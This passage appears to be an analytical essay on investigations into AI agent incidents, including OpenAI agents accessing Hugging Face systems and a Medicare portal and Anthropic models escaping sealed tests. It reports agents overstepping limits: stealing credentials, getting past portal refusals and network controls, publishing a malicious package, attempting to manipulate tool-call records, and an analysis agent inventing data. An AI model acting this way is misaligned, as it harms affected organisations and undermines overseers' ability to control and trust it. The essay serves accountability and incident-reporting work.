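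OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this. According to the report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The METR investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, so they couldn't comment on the difference. Both accounts could be true if the log was intact but contained a misleading command. An outside record of the programs that ran, like the ledger Dai and colleagues kept, should reveal the substitution.

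The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though other agents using this model had joined the attack. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of the model lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They also think nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

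The investigators' independence was also limited. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. The investigators took no payment but used free model access that they value at about $400,000. They report that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some drafting decisions. Their report is better evidence than a company's own account but weaker than the findings of an inquiry with the power to demand records.

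Investigators disagreed about the agents' motives even with the agents' reasoning available. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. The owner of a copied dataset can learn that an agent copied it without knowing why.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found the Medicare incident while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the agent accessed non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June and OpenAI learnt of this in August. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after learning of it.

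A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but now thought it better to give partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare.

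If he is right, either the agency's own logs didn't capture the access or nobody noticed that they had. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent got in, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. These refusals would have been an early warning if the portal logged them and somebody reviewed the log. His statement doesn't make clear whether he was relying on the portal's log or OpenAI's transcripts.

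Most Australians probably wanted to know whether the agent had read anyone's health records. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of this. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregate statistics, with no personal medical data. His answer is more reassuring because if the portal never held patient records, the agent couldn't have read them there, whether or not OpenAI's transcripts are complete.

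That reasoning applies only to this portal. Information Age reports that OpenAI's agents accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites. Each site would need its own account of what data it held and what the agents received.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. That finding depends on how much OpenAI has searched. Its review goes back to runs from November 2025, covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses some 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites, which likewise depends on how much Anthropic has searched.

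If every run had a short entry listing the outside addresses it contacted, OpenAI could find most visits to Australian government sites with a simple query. But the entry might omit addresses contacted by an agent that had got round its network controls, so OpenAI would still need to search the transcripts to find the worst cases.

Transcripts also can't show when people at a company or an agency learnt of an incident. An inquiry needs ordinary correspondence to establish that. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts and reports delays and worries in Canberra.

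### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's search of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July, the company had found three incidents, involving six runs. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

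The search was probably quick because it only had to establish whether Claude had reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed off. Anthropic already had the transcripts, but the earliest incidents dated from April. The company acknowledges that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Keeping every transcript was essential. Four of the six runs affected one organisation, and the other two organisations had one run each. If Anthropic had kept a random 10% of its transcripts, there would have been a 53% chance (0.9 to the power 6) of losing all six. The chance of keeping at least one run from each incident would have been only about 0.3%:

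(1 − 0.9⁴) × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0034

The three incidents left different kinds of evidence:

- Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from one organisation and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. The post doesn't give the number of rows that the model read, so the database's size is only an upper limit.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude obtained and then used to reach more of the company's infrastructure.
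- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The second incident shows that people can count affected organisations differently. Anthropic counts the security company as one of the three, but the package also ran on 14 other systems. The post doesn't identify the owners of those systems, who might reasonably want to know what the package did there. The package registry's download records could help to trace them.

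By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had detected the activity beforehand. The company says it is working with them to repair the damage, but its post includes no statement from either organisation and does not describe what their logs contain. The evidence of what the models took therefore comes mainly from Anthropic. The company was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts, and it planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript.

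### Comparing the cases

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Five customer datasets, production credentials and four private code repositories | Non-public aggregate statistics | Credentials, and a database with several hundred rows |
| Transmission | Private data to public datasets, an outside account and OpenAI's test environment | Statistics to OpenAI's agent | Credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up |
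| State change | New containers and datasets, and a draft code change that never reached production | The statements described above concern access only | A malicious package on a public registry for about an hour |
| Main source of the answer | Hugging Face's logs, agent logs recovered from an outside machine, and OpenAI's transcripts | OpenAI's review of past runs, and the government's account of what the portal held | Anthropic's transcripts |
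| Delay before the affected party knew | Up to five days through its own detection, or nine days until OpenAI told it | 84 days | Three to four months for the earliest incidents |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems fastest because it was monitoring them. The other two cases were discovered mainly through the developer's transcripts, which the developer didn't search until months later. Missing records caused little of the delay in any of the cases. OpenAI's staff saw signs in June but didn't grasp their importance, Anthropic hadn't searched for this kind of activity, and OpenAI waited after learning about the Medicare access.

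The Hugging Face case also has the most reliable answers, because two companies had separate evidence about the same actions, though neither had a complete account. The organisations affected by Anthropic's incidents could provide a similar check by publishing what their own logs contain, but they may prefer not to discuss a breach in public.

An insurer with default telemetry would be in a weaker position than either developer, because its traces might not show which websites its agent had contacted.

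### What an incident report should contain

METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that investigators would mainly ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR would like independent researchers to conduct these investigations, or at least review them.

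This would help developers prevent the next incident, as would the information on causes that Ezell and colleagues called for in 2025. An affected organisation needs more basic information sooner, such as the date, the site and a list of what the agent received. Services Australia could have begun checking its systems in August if OpenAI had sent it these details, even without explaining why the agent was there.

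A first report to an affected organisation could be limited to these points:

1. The systems the agent contacted, with times and any account it used.
2. What it received, and where it sent that data.
3. What it changed, and whether the change is still in place.
4. Which logs the developer has searched, for which dates, and what it has yet to search.
5. Which logs the recipient should preserve, and whom to contact.

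The fourth point keeps readers from taking "we found no patient records" as a complete answer when the search has barely started. The fifth is urgent because the recipient's logs may be about to expire. By the time OpenAI emailed Services Australia, any log with a 60-day retention period would have lost its entries for 18 June.

Early reports will contain mistakes. Dubach describes several changes to the public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion, including one that replaced a firm statement about answer keys with a more cautious one about apparent connections. He argues that such changes don't mean the reporting failed, as long as each correction is dated and readers can see what changed. This seems right, and it removes one of the better excuses for delaying a report.

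The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Any such law would have to specify when the reporting period begins. If OpenAI had had 72 hours from learning of the Medicare access, as the GDPR allows for personal data breaches, its notice would have been due no later than 3 September. But a deadline that runs from discovery gives companies no incentive to look for incidents. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying its incidents, which was still months after the earliest ones occurred.

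OpenAI's August plan sets a 30-minute target for alerting its own staff once its monitoring detects worrying activity. It also calls for clearer rules on who decides to notify affected parties, but sets no deadline for notifying them. By October, Kwon was telling the inquiry that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately. A law to make that promise enforceable would also need to require companies to search their agents' records regularly, even when nobody has complained.
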